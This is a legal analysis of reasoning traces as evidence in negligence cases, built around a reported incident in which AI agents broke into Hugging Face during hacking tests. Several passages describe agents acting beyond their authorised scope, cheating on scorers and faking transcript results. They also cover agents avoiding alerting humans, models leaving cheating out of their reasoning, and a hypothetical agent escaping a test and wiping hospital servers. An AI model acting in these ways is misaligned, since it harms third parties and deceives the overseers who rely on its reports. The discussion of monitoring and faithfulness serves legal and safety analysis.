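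Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, The Vanguard USA reports. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed reports. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's allegations.

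## Using a reasoning trace as evidence

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote about what they were doing as they did it, and LASST's complaint against OpenAI quotes some of that writing. A line from a reasoning trace can be strong evidence on one question in a negligence case and worthless on another. A plaintiff might use it to prove how the harm came about, that the developer had notice of a danger or missed a warning, or that the model acted against its instructions.

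### Four uses of a trace

Suppose a developer is testing an agent's hacking skills when the agent escapes the test environment and wipes a hospital's servers. The hospital sues and obtains four of the model's reasoning traces.

The model wrote the first trace during training in March: "The package server forwards requests. I can reach the internet through it." An engineer read it the next day and emailed her manager about it. This is good evidence of notice, because the developer knew of a possible gap three months before the test. The trace doesn't prove that the gap existed, since the model may have been wrong, but a careful company checks a credible warning without waiting for proof. If nobody had read the trace, it would prove only that the words were on the developer's computers.

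At 2:10 a.m. during the test, the model wrote, "Outside host answered. Looking for a way into its backups." Nobody looked at the trace until 9:00 a.m., when the servers were already blank. The hospital can use the trace to show that the developer missed a warning. But the trace doesn't show that reasonable care required someone to be reading it at 2:10, that a reader would have noticed this line among thousands of others, or that she could have stopped the agent in time. The hospital needs other evidence for those three points, such as what overnight monitoring would have cost and how long a shutdown takes.

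At 4:30 the model wrote, "Disk full. Deleting old archives to make room for my tools." This helps explain how the harm happened because it shows investigators what to look for in the hospital's own logs. If the logs record deletions at 4:31, the hospital has a convincing sequence of events. But the logs are what prove the deletions, and the trace adds only a reason, which may not be the real one. The hospital must still prove that a precaution the developer skipped would have saved the archives.

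The last trace comes from just before the escape: "Instructions are to stay on the test network. Can't finish there, so continuing outside." Together with the actual instructions, it supports the claim that the model acted against them and that nobody sent it to attack a hospital. It doesn't prove a breach of duty, because a careful developer's model can also disobey. The developer may even cite the trace as proof that it gave the right instruction. The hospital would then need evidence that the developer knew the model often ignored such instructions and still relied on one.

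### What the company knew

Section 2332 of the California Civil Code generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn at work and ought to pass on. Lawyers call this imputed knowledge.

A model's apparent knowledge, by contrast, is not imputed to its developer. In law, an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf. Software engineers also use the word for programs, but the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. When an AI agent writes "this is out of scope", no person has learned anything that could be imputed to the developer. Imputing what the model wrote would make a developer legally aware of everything its models ever wrote, including mistakes and fiction.

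An unread reasoning trace is like an unread alarm log. If a bank's alarm system records that a door opened at three in the morning and nobody checks the record, the bank doesn't know about the door, but it could have known. Legally, a company has constructive knowledge of a fact if it would have discovered that fact by taking reasonable care.

In *Ortega v. Kmart* (2001), a customer slipped on spilled milk and couldn't show how long it had been on the floor. The California Supreme Court held that if the store hadn't inspected the aisle within a reasonable time, a jury could infer that the milk had been there long enough for a careful store to find it. The hospital has better evidence of timing than the customer did, because the developer's records can show when the model wrote the warning. But a developer's duty to read traces is much less settled than a shop's duty to inspect its floors.

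The research project Failure First takes a similar view of negligence cases. It treats a trace as evidence of what information was available inside a company's system, and leaves open whether any person knew it. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) would let courts infer more from a system's behavior. It proposes using the system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. The aim is to attribute fault to the people who shaped the system without treating the system as a legal person.

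The safety features are good evidence in a negligence case because people chose them. The model's predictions need more caution. If a model predicts during a task that a deletion will destroy a hospital's records, that doesn't mean its developer could have predicted the deletion before the task began.

Constructive knowledge is enough for negligence, but an unread trace can't prove the actual knowledge that recklessness and malice generally require. A court might find actual knowledge if there is evidence that an executive told staff not to read the traces because he suspected what they would find.

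### When a trace comes too late

Notice concerns what the developer knew, or should have known, when it made the decision the plaintiff criticizes. If the hospital argues that the developer should never have started the June test, the 2:10 trace doesn't help, because it didn't exist when the test began. The March trace is early enough. If the hospital argues that someone should have stopped the test during the night, the 2:10 trace is useful, because there were still more than two hours to act. In an accident that lasts four seconds, a trace written during the accident comes too late for anyone to act on it.

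The same distinction applies to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, so nothing the agents wrote on 8 July can show that it was careless to resume. Those traces could instead support a claim that OpenAI should have stopped the agents before they broke in on 11 July. OpenAI says that the trace monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That comes close to conceding that the traces contained a readable warning, but not that a reasonable laboratory would have been monitoring these tests in July. OpenAI says its earlier monitoring had concentrated on employees' use of models for coding.

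Traces from the months before July are more promising evidence of notice. After the attack, OpenAI used its latest research techniques to review traces, actions and final outputs from millions of past training and testing runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe computer systems outside the limits of a task had both increased during the training that contributed to the main model in the attack. Unauthorized messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data the agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

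OpenAI could raise its hindsight argument again, since it says hindsight has improved its ability to find this behavior. The jury would have to decide what a careful developer would have found in the same files with the methods it had in June.

### What investigators inferred from the Hugging Face traces

The three outside investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its full, unsummarized reasoning. Most came from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board between 7 and 13 July, which returned 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so three people couldn't have read them all in six days. Wijk and colleagues had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and checked selected passages themselves. The agents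 produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The investigators concluded that the agents often recognized they were doing something unintended. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another described the attack as outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators based this finding on automated searches of only 10 to 30 transcripts. These transcripts are good evidence that such reasoning occurred, but weak evidence of how common it was among the 700 agents that took part.

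The investigators searched the whole collection for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. One wrote, "We can notify? No user." Agents sometimes hesitated on ethical grounds, but this rarely changed what they did. In one case, an agent asked on the message board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering.

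The analysis examined the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring software and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' work. The analysis classified the scoring software as the main motive for about 60 and solutions or other agents' work for about 30, though the investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's account of the same attack describes models trying to find or steal solutions. The difference matters little for negligence because both are forms of cheating, but it shows that careful readers can infer different motives from the same events.

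Wijk and colleagues are open about what they couldn't establish. Their analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent labeled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code "isolated diagnostics", GPT-5.6 Sol didn't make clear that the agent was being deceptive. The investigators couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, because the same model had taken part in the attack. They also couldn't question the internal research model, because OpenAI had shut it down.

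Most transcripts were missing a little activity, often because an agent's software environment had reset. The agents had also learned to fake entries. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain a command whose recorded result was false. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned the word "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

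The agents faked entries because they believed the test's automated scorer would read their transcripts. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so hundreds of agents organized their work around a check that didn't exist. Their traces are good evidence of what they assumed about the test, but they aren't evidence of how it worked.

None of this establishes what OpenAI's staff knew, because the investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. The LessWrong essay *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning and none of its employees'. The lack of employee reasoning would matter more to a plaintiff trying to prove notice.

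### Whether the words match the computation

Even an accurate copy of a trace may not faithfully reflect the reasoning that produced the model's answer. Researchers test faithfulness by introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether the trace mentions it.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a planted flaw let them score well with wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in five of six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

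Both models are now old, and the tasks were much simpler than a cyberattack. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it can hardly plan a cyberattack lasting several days that way. When METR repeated the experiment later in 2025 with hints so complicated that a model had to work through them in writing, the traces almost always showed that the model had used them. A trace is therefore more reliable evidence of the steps in a long plan than of a bias or motive that the model didn't need to work out.

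More recent evidence is mixed. Failure First describes an experiment, published in 2026, in which researchers inserted reasoning into models' traces across 75,000 controlled trials. Even when the inserted text determined the answers, the models gave other explanations for their answers. By contrast, OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face attack were "highly explicit" in their traces about trying to deceive the scorer. But a reviewer who searches traces for explicit deception will miss any model that deceived without writing about it.

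Newer models' traces may be harder to read. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the traces of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, are harder to monitor. A trace can be hard to monitor simply because it is terse or oddly worded, so these traces aren't necessarily less faithful. But a lawyer shouldn't assume that research findings about one model's traces hold for the next model.

The value of a trace as evidence also depends on how the developer trained the model. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalized a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it often kept cheating but stopped writing about it. If a model was trained this way, a trace that doesn't mention cheating deserves little weight, so a plaintiff should ask whether the developer ever rewarded or penalized the contents of the model's traces.

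A reasoning trace that shows no misconduct can mislead a jury, because the agent may have left the misconduct out. Suppose agents used a forbidden shortcut in 100 of 200 runs and mentioned it in 25 of those 100, the same rate as Claude in Anthropic's experiment. Of the 175 traces that don't mention the shortcut, 75, or 43%, come from runs in which the agent used it. A trace that doesn't mention the shortcut therefore lowers the chance that the agent used it only from 50% to 43%. If agents mentioned the shortcut in 90% of the runs in which they used it, such a trace would lower the chance to about 9%. A developer that offers such a trace as proof of good behavior should have to show whether its agents mention shortcuts at a rate closer to 25% or 90%.

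A damning trace can mislead as well. One agent in the Hugging Face attack considered using a different piece of code because it would be "less suspicious". According to the GPT-5.6 Sol agent that analyzed the trace, this meant less likely to trigger an automatic filter for dangerous web links, but a jury could read it as an attempt to hide a crime. A model may also write a sinister sentence because it resembles sentences in its training text, or give a reason that had no effect on what it did. A jury should therefore look for supporting evidence outside the trace, such as a server log, the instructions the model received, or the same behavior in repeated tests.

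### Relevance and authenticity

In a federal court, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less likely. A trace will often pass that test, but the plaintiff has to identify the fact she wants to prove with it. A judge could admit the hospital's 4:30 trace to show how the archives disappeared, but tell the jurors not to use it as proof that the developer had notice.

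Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value. Developers will rely on this rule because traces can sound human. When an agent found a way to extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers, it wrote, "BOOM! It works." Jurors may picture a gleeful burglar and want to punish the company for the agent's tone, which proves nothing about how careful the company was. The usual remedy would be to exclude the most colorful lines if they add nothing and keep the ones that describe what the agent did.

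The plaintiff must also authenticate the trace, which means producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what she claims. Rule 901(b)(9) allows her to authenticate a computer system's output by describing the system and showing that it produces an accurate result. An engineer can usually do this in a written certificate instead of testifying. A developer that handed over the trace from its own records will have trouble arguing that it was forged.

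An accurate result here means an accurate record of the text the model produced, not a correct explanation of the model's behavior. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, discusses the criticism that the rule's wording confuses authenticity with reliability, and a proposal to abolish the rule. Traces illustrate the problem because an authentic trace can be wrong about everything in it. A genuine copy of one of the Hugging Face transcripts with faked results would record a command that never ran, so a party relying on the recorded actions should compare them with logs the agent couldn't reach.

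### Hearsay and a machine's words

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as evidence that the statement is true. Courts generally exclude it because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. The federal rules define a statement as something a person asserts, so a model's words are probably not hearsay.

Courts have already reached this result for simpler machines. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker and coordinates generated automatically by Google Earth were not hearsay. The California Supreme Court took the same view of a red-light camera's automatic data in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014). A reasoning trace looks much more like human speech than coordinates do, and a judge may find the comparison uncomfortable. But there is still no person to call as a witness, and the natural objection to a trace is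 that it is unreliable.

Failure First proposes admitting traces under the business records exception to the hearsay rule, but notes that the exception requires a record from a person with knowledge. If a trace isn't hearsay, the plaintiff doesn't need the exception.

This also helps developers. A company usually can't offer its own employee's statement that he was being careful, because that is hearsay when the company offers it. The hearsay rule wouldn't stop it from offering a model's trace containing the words "staying within the test network, as instructed". Jurors could then hear a self-serving account from a source that nobody can cross-examine, and the plaintiff's best answer would be the research on whether traces faithfully reflect a model's reasoning.

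The hearsay rule still covers what people write about traces. If the engineer in the hospital example emailed her manager about the March trace, the hospital could use the email against her employer, because the rules allow a party to use an opponent's own statements, including those its employees make about their work. For the same reason, Hugging Face could use OpenAI's published report against OpenAI. The outside investigators don't work for OpenAI, so their report would be hearsay if offered to prove its findings, and they would probably have to testify. A trace can also contain hearsay if the model copies a claim from someone's blog, because the claim is still that person's statement.

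### Experts and proposed Rule 707

Most jurors couldn't understand these traces without help. The agents at OpenAI called themselves "poisoned" when they had seen an answer they weren't supposed to see, and used "sacrifice" when one of them risked failing its own task to gather information for the others. Even the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until their third visit, when they learned it was an agent's name.

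Under Rule 702, a party offering an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury, that she has enough facts, that her methods are reliable, and that she applied them reliably. An expert could easily explain what "poisoned" meant by showing the jury how agents used the word. She would have more trouble testifying that most of the agents knew they were breaking the rules if her only support was another model's search of 30 transcripts.

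She could strengthen her method by having two people label a few hundred randomly chosen transcripts without seeing the model's labels, and measuring how often the model disagreed with them. She should also explain how faithful this model's traces are, because an error rate for reading the text doesn't measure whether the text is true. California's state courts, which are hearing many of the suits against OpenAI, apply their own rules, but since *Sargon Enterprises v. USC* (2012) they too have had to exclude expert opinions based on speculation.

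A party might try to avoid calling the expert by giving the jury a model's written analysis of the transcripts. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the proposed rule would apply Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, if a human witness giving the same evidence would have to meet them. It wouldn't cover the output of basic scientific instruments.

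The proposed rule would probably not cover a trace offered only to show what a model wrote during an attack, because that isn't an expert opinion. It would cover a report in which GPT-5.6 Sol concludes that 60 of 100 agents joined the attack to learn about the scoring software. The hardest case would be a trace in which the model explains the cause of its own accident, such as "the shared password caused the breach", if the plaintiff offers it as proof of that cause.

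Rule 707 is not in force and won't be soon. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments and held two hearings, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). In May 2026 it decided not to advance the proposal, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee above it sent the rule back in June for revision and further study, as Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that a small conference with technical experts is set for 15 October. Until a new rule takes effect, judges can use their existing powers under Rules 403, 702 and 901.

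No American court appears to have ruled on whether a reasoning trace is admissible or what it can prove. Failure First wrote in about March 2026 that no court had addressed whether a model was "aware" of a risk in any legal sense, and no such ruling had been reported by December. LASST's suit could produce the first such ruling. But a ruling on a motion to dismiss would take the allegations as true, as in *Garcia*, so the judge may not need to decide how reliable the traces are.

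## Obtaining, keeping and monitoring reasoning traces

A trace can help a plaintiff only if the developer still has it and hands it over. The hospital in the earlier example has its own server logs, but everything the agent wrote before it wiped the servers is on the developer's computers.

### Why the raw trace must come from the developer

Even paying customers often see only a summary of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw text, which rivals could use to train their own models. It also wanted to monitor the reasoning without training the model to make it presentable to users.

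A summary of a reasoning trace may omit the only relevant line. The summary is still worth requesting in a misuse case because it shows what the user saw, while the raw trace shows what the developer could have seen. An internal test has no customer, so outsiders see neither the summary nor the raw trace.

The hospital generally has to sue before it can demand anything from the developer. California doesn't allow discovery before a lawsuit just to find out whether there is a claim, whereas an English court can order a likely defendant to disclose documents in advance. The hospital's lawyers will have to write their complaint from its own logs and public reports. Until they can request the traces, their main concern is keeping the developer from deleting them.

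### When the duty to preserve begins

Companies may usually delete data, but they have a duty to preserve evidence once they should expect a lawsuit. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a school's camera system had erased video connected with an alleged assault on a student. A California appeals court held that the duty begins once a lawsuit is probable or likely, and that routine automatic deletion is no excuse after that.

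By this test, OpenAI probably had to start preserving evidence by 20 July 2026, when it linked its agents to a break-in that Hugging Face had already announced. But the evidence of notice dates from before then. When an agent reached the internet in May without doing any known damage, a lawsuit was only a possibility, so OpenAI could lawfully have let the traces from that incident expire on its normal schedule. Its later review of millions of past runs suggests that it kept a great many traces anyway.

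### What to request

A plaintiff's lawyer should send a letter at once that lists the records the developer must keep.

| Record | What it can help prove |
|---|---|
| Raw traces, with times | What the model wrote, and when someone could have read it |
| Tool and network logs | What the agent did |
| Alerts from automated monitors, and the staff's responses | What people at the company knew and did |
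| Records of who opened each trace | Whether anyone read a warning |
| The model version, its instructions and its software | Whether experts can reproduce the behavior |
| Training records | Whether training gave the model a reason to write misleading traces |

Lawyers may overlook the need to preserve the model version. If the developer deletes its weights, no expert can rerun the model to see how often it disobeys the same instruction.

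Once the hospital has sued, it can formally request these records, but the judge can limit any request whose burden is out of proportion to the case. A demand for every trace the company has ever stored would fail. The hospital could first request traces from the agents that reached its servers, then training traces that mention the same security gap.

### The attorneys general's demands

The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states wrote to Sam Altman on 3 August about the Hugging Face attack. They listed 11 categories of material to preserve, including records of earlier intrusions and any employee's request for more human monitoring of tests. They warned that OpenAI could face sanctions for spoliation (destroying or losing evidence it should have kept). They also cited press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests and that staff sometimes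 struggled to keep up with the data. If true, those reports would help show that OpenAI knew its monitoring was weak.

The letter was a request, but it made it hard for OpenAI to claim later that it had not expected litigation. Alabama followed it with a binding demand that month. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) requires OpenAI to account for any relevant document that no longer exists, including who destroyed it, when, how and why. OpenAI must also identify every employee who raised a concern about the safety of model testing.

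Private lawyers could copy much of this, with two changes. The first is to name reasoning traces explicitly, which neither the letter nor Alabama's list of requests does. Alabama's definition of a document is broad enough to cover them, but naming them would avoid a dispute over this. The second is to request the original files, with their timestamps. Alabama asks for page images with searchable text, which suits emails, but a transcript of a million tokens would fill well over 1,000 pages.

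A coalition of states demanded documents from OpenAI in June about the safety of ChatGPT's users (Mealha, *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push*, 2026). California served its own subpoena on 1 October (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A private plaintiff has no automatic right to what the states collect, but she can ask OpenAI for the same documents.

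### What a court can do if traces are gone

Suppose the developer's system deletes the hospital's traces a month after the accident because nobody turned off automatic deletion. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the judge first asks whether the developer should have preserved the traces, whether it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and whether anything can replace them. If the loss hurts the hospital's case, the judge can order measures to repair the damage, such as letting the hospital tell the jury about the missing traces.

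The judge can go further only if the developer meant to deprive the hospital of the evidence. She can then tell the jurors to presume that the traces were unfavorable to the developer, which lawyers call an adverse inference, or decide the case in the hospital's favor. A developer that carelessly let the deletion continue avoids these penalties.

California juries may also draw an adverse inference when a party has deliberately destroyed evidence. But in *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998), the California Supreme Court refused to let a plaintiff bring a separate claim against an opponent for destroying evidence.

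### The *New York Times* orders

The nearest precedent comes from a copyright case in which the *New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI in federal court in New York. The publishers wanted chat logs that might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase. That duty ended by agreement in September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

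Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. The company objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, and offered to search for the relevant ones itself. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

These orders concerned users' conversations, not traces from internal tests, but they should encourage plaintiffs. A court may order a very large production if sampling and strict confidentiality can protect the people involved, and it does not have to let the defendant choose the sample by keyword. Keyword searches would work badly on the Hugging Face traces because agents gave ordinary words like "poisoned" their own meanings.

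### Privacy, trade secrets and privilege

Privacy is a weaker objection to producing traces from an internal test, because no user confided anything in the model. The traces may still contain other people's secrets, such as the private data the agents copied from Hugging Face. A judge might order the developer to redact that data before another plaintiff sees the traces.

A developer has a better argument about trade secrets, since traces can reveal how it trains its models. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a tire accident wanted the company's secret rubber formulas. A California appeals court required them to show specifically why they needed the formulas to prove their case, and found that they had not. The hospital could easily show why it needs the traces from the accident, but not why it needs a year of unrelated training data. Courts usually compromise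 by ordering that only the other side's lawyers and experts may see the material.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court applied it to a company's internal investigation, but held that it doesn't protect the underlying facts. The hospital can therefore demand the 2:10 trace, but not an engineer's confidential memo about it to the company's lawyer.

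Related rules protect documents that a company prepares because of a lawsuit, but they may not cover a report that the company would have written anyway. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without litigation. A developer that routinely investigates every serious escape may also have to hand over its reports.

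### Whether reasonable care requires reading traces

No reasonable developer has its staff read every trace. If the roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face investigation averaged a million tokens each, one person would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read them.

Software can do most of the reading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a model's reasoning together with other relevant information and flags suspicious behavior, which the developer can block or review. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring, which also inspects the model's internal activity, adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

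Suppose a week of hacking tests uses $1 million of computing. Monitoring would cost $200,000 at OpenAI's rate, plus $50,000 for staff on call. If it would cut the chance of a $50 million intrusion from 2% to 1%, it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm for $250,000. Under the Hand formula, skipping it is a breach. (Apart from OpenAI's 20%, the figures are invented.)

Now suppose the model only sorts documents, without tools or a network connection, and the chance of the same loss is 1 in 100,000. Halving that chance would prevent $250 of expected harm, so the developer can reasonably skip the monitoring. A duty to monitor should therefore depend on what the model can do and what it can access.

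The developer will argue that the 20% figure leaves out the cost of building the system. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, partly to extend its monitoring. But only part of such a cost counts toward any one run.

The monitor also has to work quickly enough to prevent harm. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and its staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the hospital example, the agent wrote at 2:10 a.m. that an outside host had answered, and it began deleting archives at 4:30. On OpenAI's schedule, staff would have had an alert by 2:40 and paused the agent by about 3:10. The hospital could use that schedule to argue that monitoring would have saved the archives.

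Some evidence suggests that monitoring can be this fast. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack through its new system, which issued an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easier test than a live attack, because OpenAI already knew about the attack when it improved the system. A real incident in September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

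Reasonable care might sometimes also affect which model a developer uses. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation required a "monitorability tax". That extra computation may be justified for routine work inside a company, but using the smaller model makes less sense in a test of what the larger one can do.

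### Having the tool, advertising it and ignoring it

A developer that already has a working monitor can't easily call monitoring impractical. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes pausing internal access to a long-running model after unexpected failures, and then adding monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions. If Hugging Face sued, its lawyers would want to know whether that monitoring was ready before the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. If it was, they could ask why OpenAI didn't use it on those tests.

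A developer that advertises its monitoring makes a promise that a plaintiff can quote against it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools. If an agent escaped from one that was not monitored, the broken promise would be evidence of carelessness, just as breaking a safety framework would be. OpenAI could also owe a duty to a customer that relied on the promise and gave up its own checks.

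Ignored alerts are the most damaging evidence against a developer. If a reviewer read an alert, understood it and let the agent continue, the plaintiff can prove actual knowledge, and possibly recklessness. If nobody opened the alert, she can still argue that the developer should have known. But a monitor that raises many alerts will raise many false ones, so the jury should consider what this alert contained and how similar ones had turned out. A developer that receives far more alerts than its staff can read needs a better filter or more staff.

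### How liability can reward not looking

Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating the risks of their models. A company that tests thoroughly can cite its diligence in court, but its records may also prove causation and show that it knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. Other industries have the same problem, but he thinks it matters more in AI because society relies on developers to discover poorly understood risks and too little regulation forces them to look.

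Suppose monitoring cuts the chance of a $50 million accident from 2% to 1%, but its records raise the victim's chance of winning a lawsuit from 30% to 80%.

Without monitoring: 2% × 30% × $50 million = $300,000

With monitoring: 1% × 80% × $50 million = $400,000

Monitoring costs the developer $250,000 and raises its expected liability by $100,000, so a company that cared only about money would skip it, even though it prevents $500,000 of expected harm to other people.

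As part of its own review, OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity tied to its agents, according to Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The notices help these organizations protect themselves but also identify OpenAI as a possible defendant.

A developer could avoid such records, for example by not looking at its traces or by deleting them after a week, before anyone expects a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan adds that the need to prove causation can favor open-weight release, because a developer that hosts a model can log how an attacker used it, while one that posts the weights usually has no such logs.

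Refusing to look at reasoning traces can be careless, and deliberate ignorance can be worse. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

This reply is only partly convincing, because the plaintiff still has to show what a monitor would have found, and without traces that may be guesswork. On the invented figures, monitoring saves the developer money only if victims win more than 65% of the cases without monitoring. They might win that often when the danger was obvious, as in a hacking test, but probably not when nobody yet understood the danger.

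### Keeping traces away from graders

A developer can also keep all of a model's reasoning traces but train the model in a way that teaches it to leave its misconduct out of them. This isn't spoliation, because the developer hasn't destroyed anything. A plaintiff would have to argue that the training itself was careless because it made the model harder to supervise.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines against showing a model's reasoning to the automated graders that score it during training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If the score doesn't depend on the reasoning trace, training doesn't directly reward the model for making the trace look good. The model's later traces are therefore more likely to show its actual reasoning, which helps engineers monitoring it for danger and a jury trying to understand an accident.

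Developers don't always keep to this practice. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally exposed the reasoning of recent models to some graders, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines that disclosure. OpenAI used an affected grader in 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It concluded that the error probably had little effect. The reviewer mostly agreed, but estimated about a 3% chance that the error had taught the models to stop mentioning worrying goals or similar matters. Anthropic made a similar mistake that exposed reasoning in 8% of training episodes for several models, including Mythos.

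The traces are still useful, but hiding the reasoning from every grader wouldn't guarantee that it is candid. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model's answers can also change its written reasoning, and that a new model can pick up habits from older models whose output it was trained on.

### Making it safer to keep records

Legislatures could require logging. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the act generally exempts testing before release, so it wouldn't cover a test like OpenAI's. An American statute could require developers to keep traces and tool logs from any run in which a model attempts to hack, in storage that nobody can alter afterward. OpenAI's guidelines already recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts.

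A second remedy is to protect honest incident reports, as aviation law already does. After a plane crash, victims can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident report in a suit for damages, but they can use other evidence. A similar rule for AI should protect the developer's analysis of an accident but not the model's reasoning traces. Otherwise, a company could keep the traces out of court by attaching them to a report.

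Courts or legislatures could also make missing records more costly for developers. The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume carelessness when a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence. An American legislature could go further and tell courts that, when a developer kept no traces of a high-risk run, they should presume monitoring would have prevented the harm. The developer should be able to rebut that presumption, since storage sometimes fails. On the invented figures, if the presumption raised the victim's chance of winning without records to 90%, skipping the monitor would cost the developer $900,000 in expected liability, while monitoring would cost it $650,000, including the price of the monitor.

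Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against a developer that failed to take reasonable measures to discover and disclose a harmful incident, or that didn't employ independent investigators. After a catastrophe, officers and directors who had not hired such investigators could be personally liable. He doubts that these measures would fully remove the incentive not to investigate, because it comes from liability itself. He therefore wants independent experts or officials to have legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. Such checks seem most necessary for internal tests, because outsiders may never learn of a danger that the developer chose not to record.

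## Choosing between negligence and stricter liability

If a developer took reasonable care and its model hurts someone anyway, the injured person gets no compensation under negligence law. Ramakrishnan says that more scholars want to change this than keep it, but still favors keeping negligence as the main rule.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin also favor negligence because its flexibility lets courts respond to new problems while holding both designers and users to reasonable care. Ramakrishnan adds that a single model can teach chemistry, write software and sell insurance, so a rule designed for one kind of danger will fit it badly.

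Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson favor strict liability for the most dangerous AI, as with storing explosives. A company that exposes strangers to a danger it can't fully control has chosen the risk and keeps the profits, so it should pay for the harm. American courts apply this rule to activities that are uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes care. Weil argues that advanced AI can fail in ways that "current science cannot predict or prevent".

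Catherine Sharkey prefers products liability. A manufacturer usually knows more about its product than anyone else, can fix a flaw for every customer at once, and can spread the cost of injuries through its prices. She argues that courts could still consider how a developer cleaned its data and tested its model.

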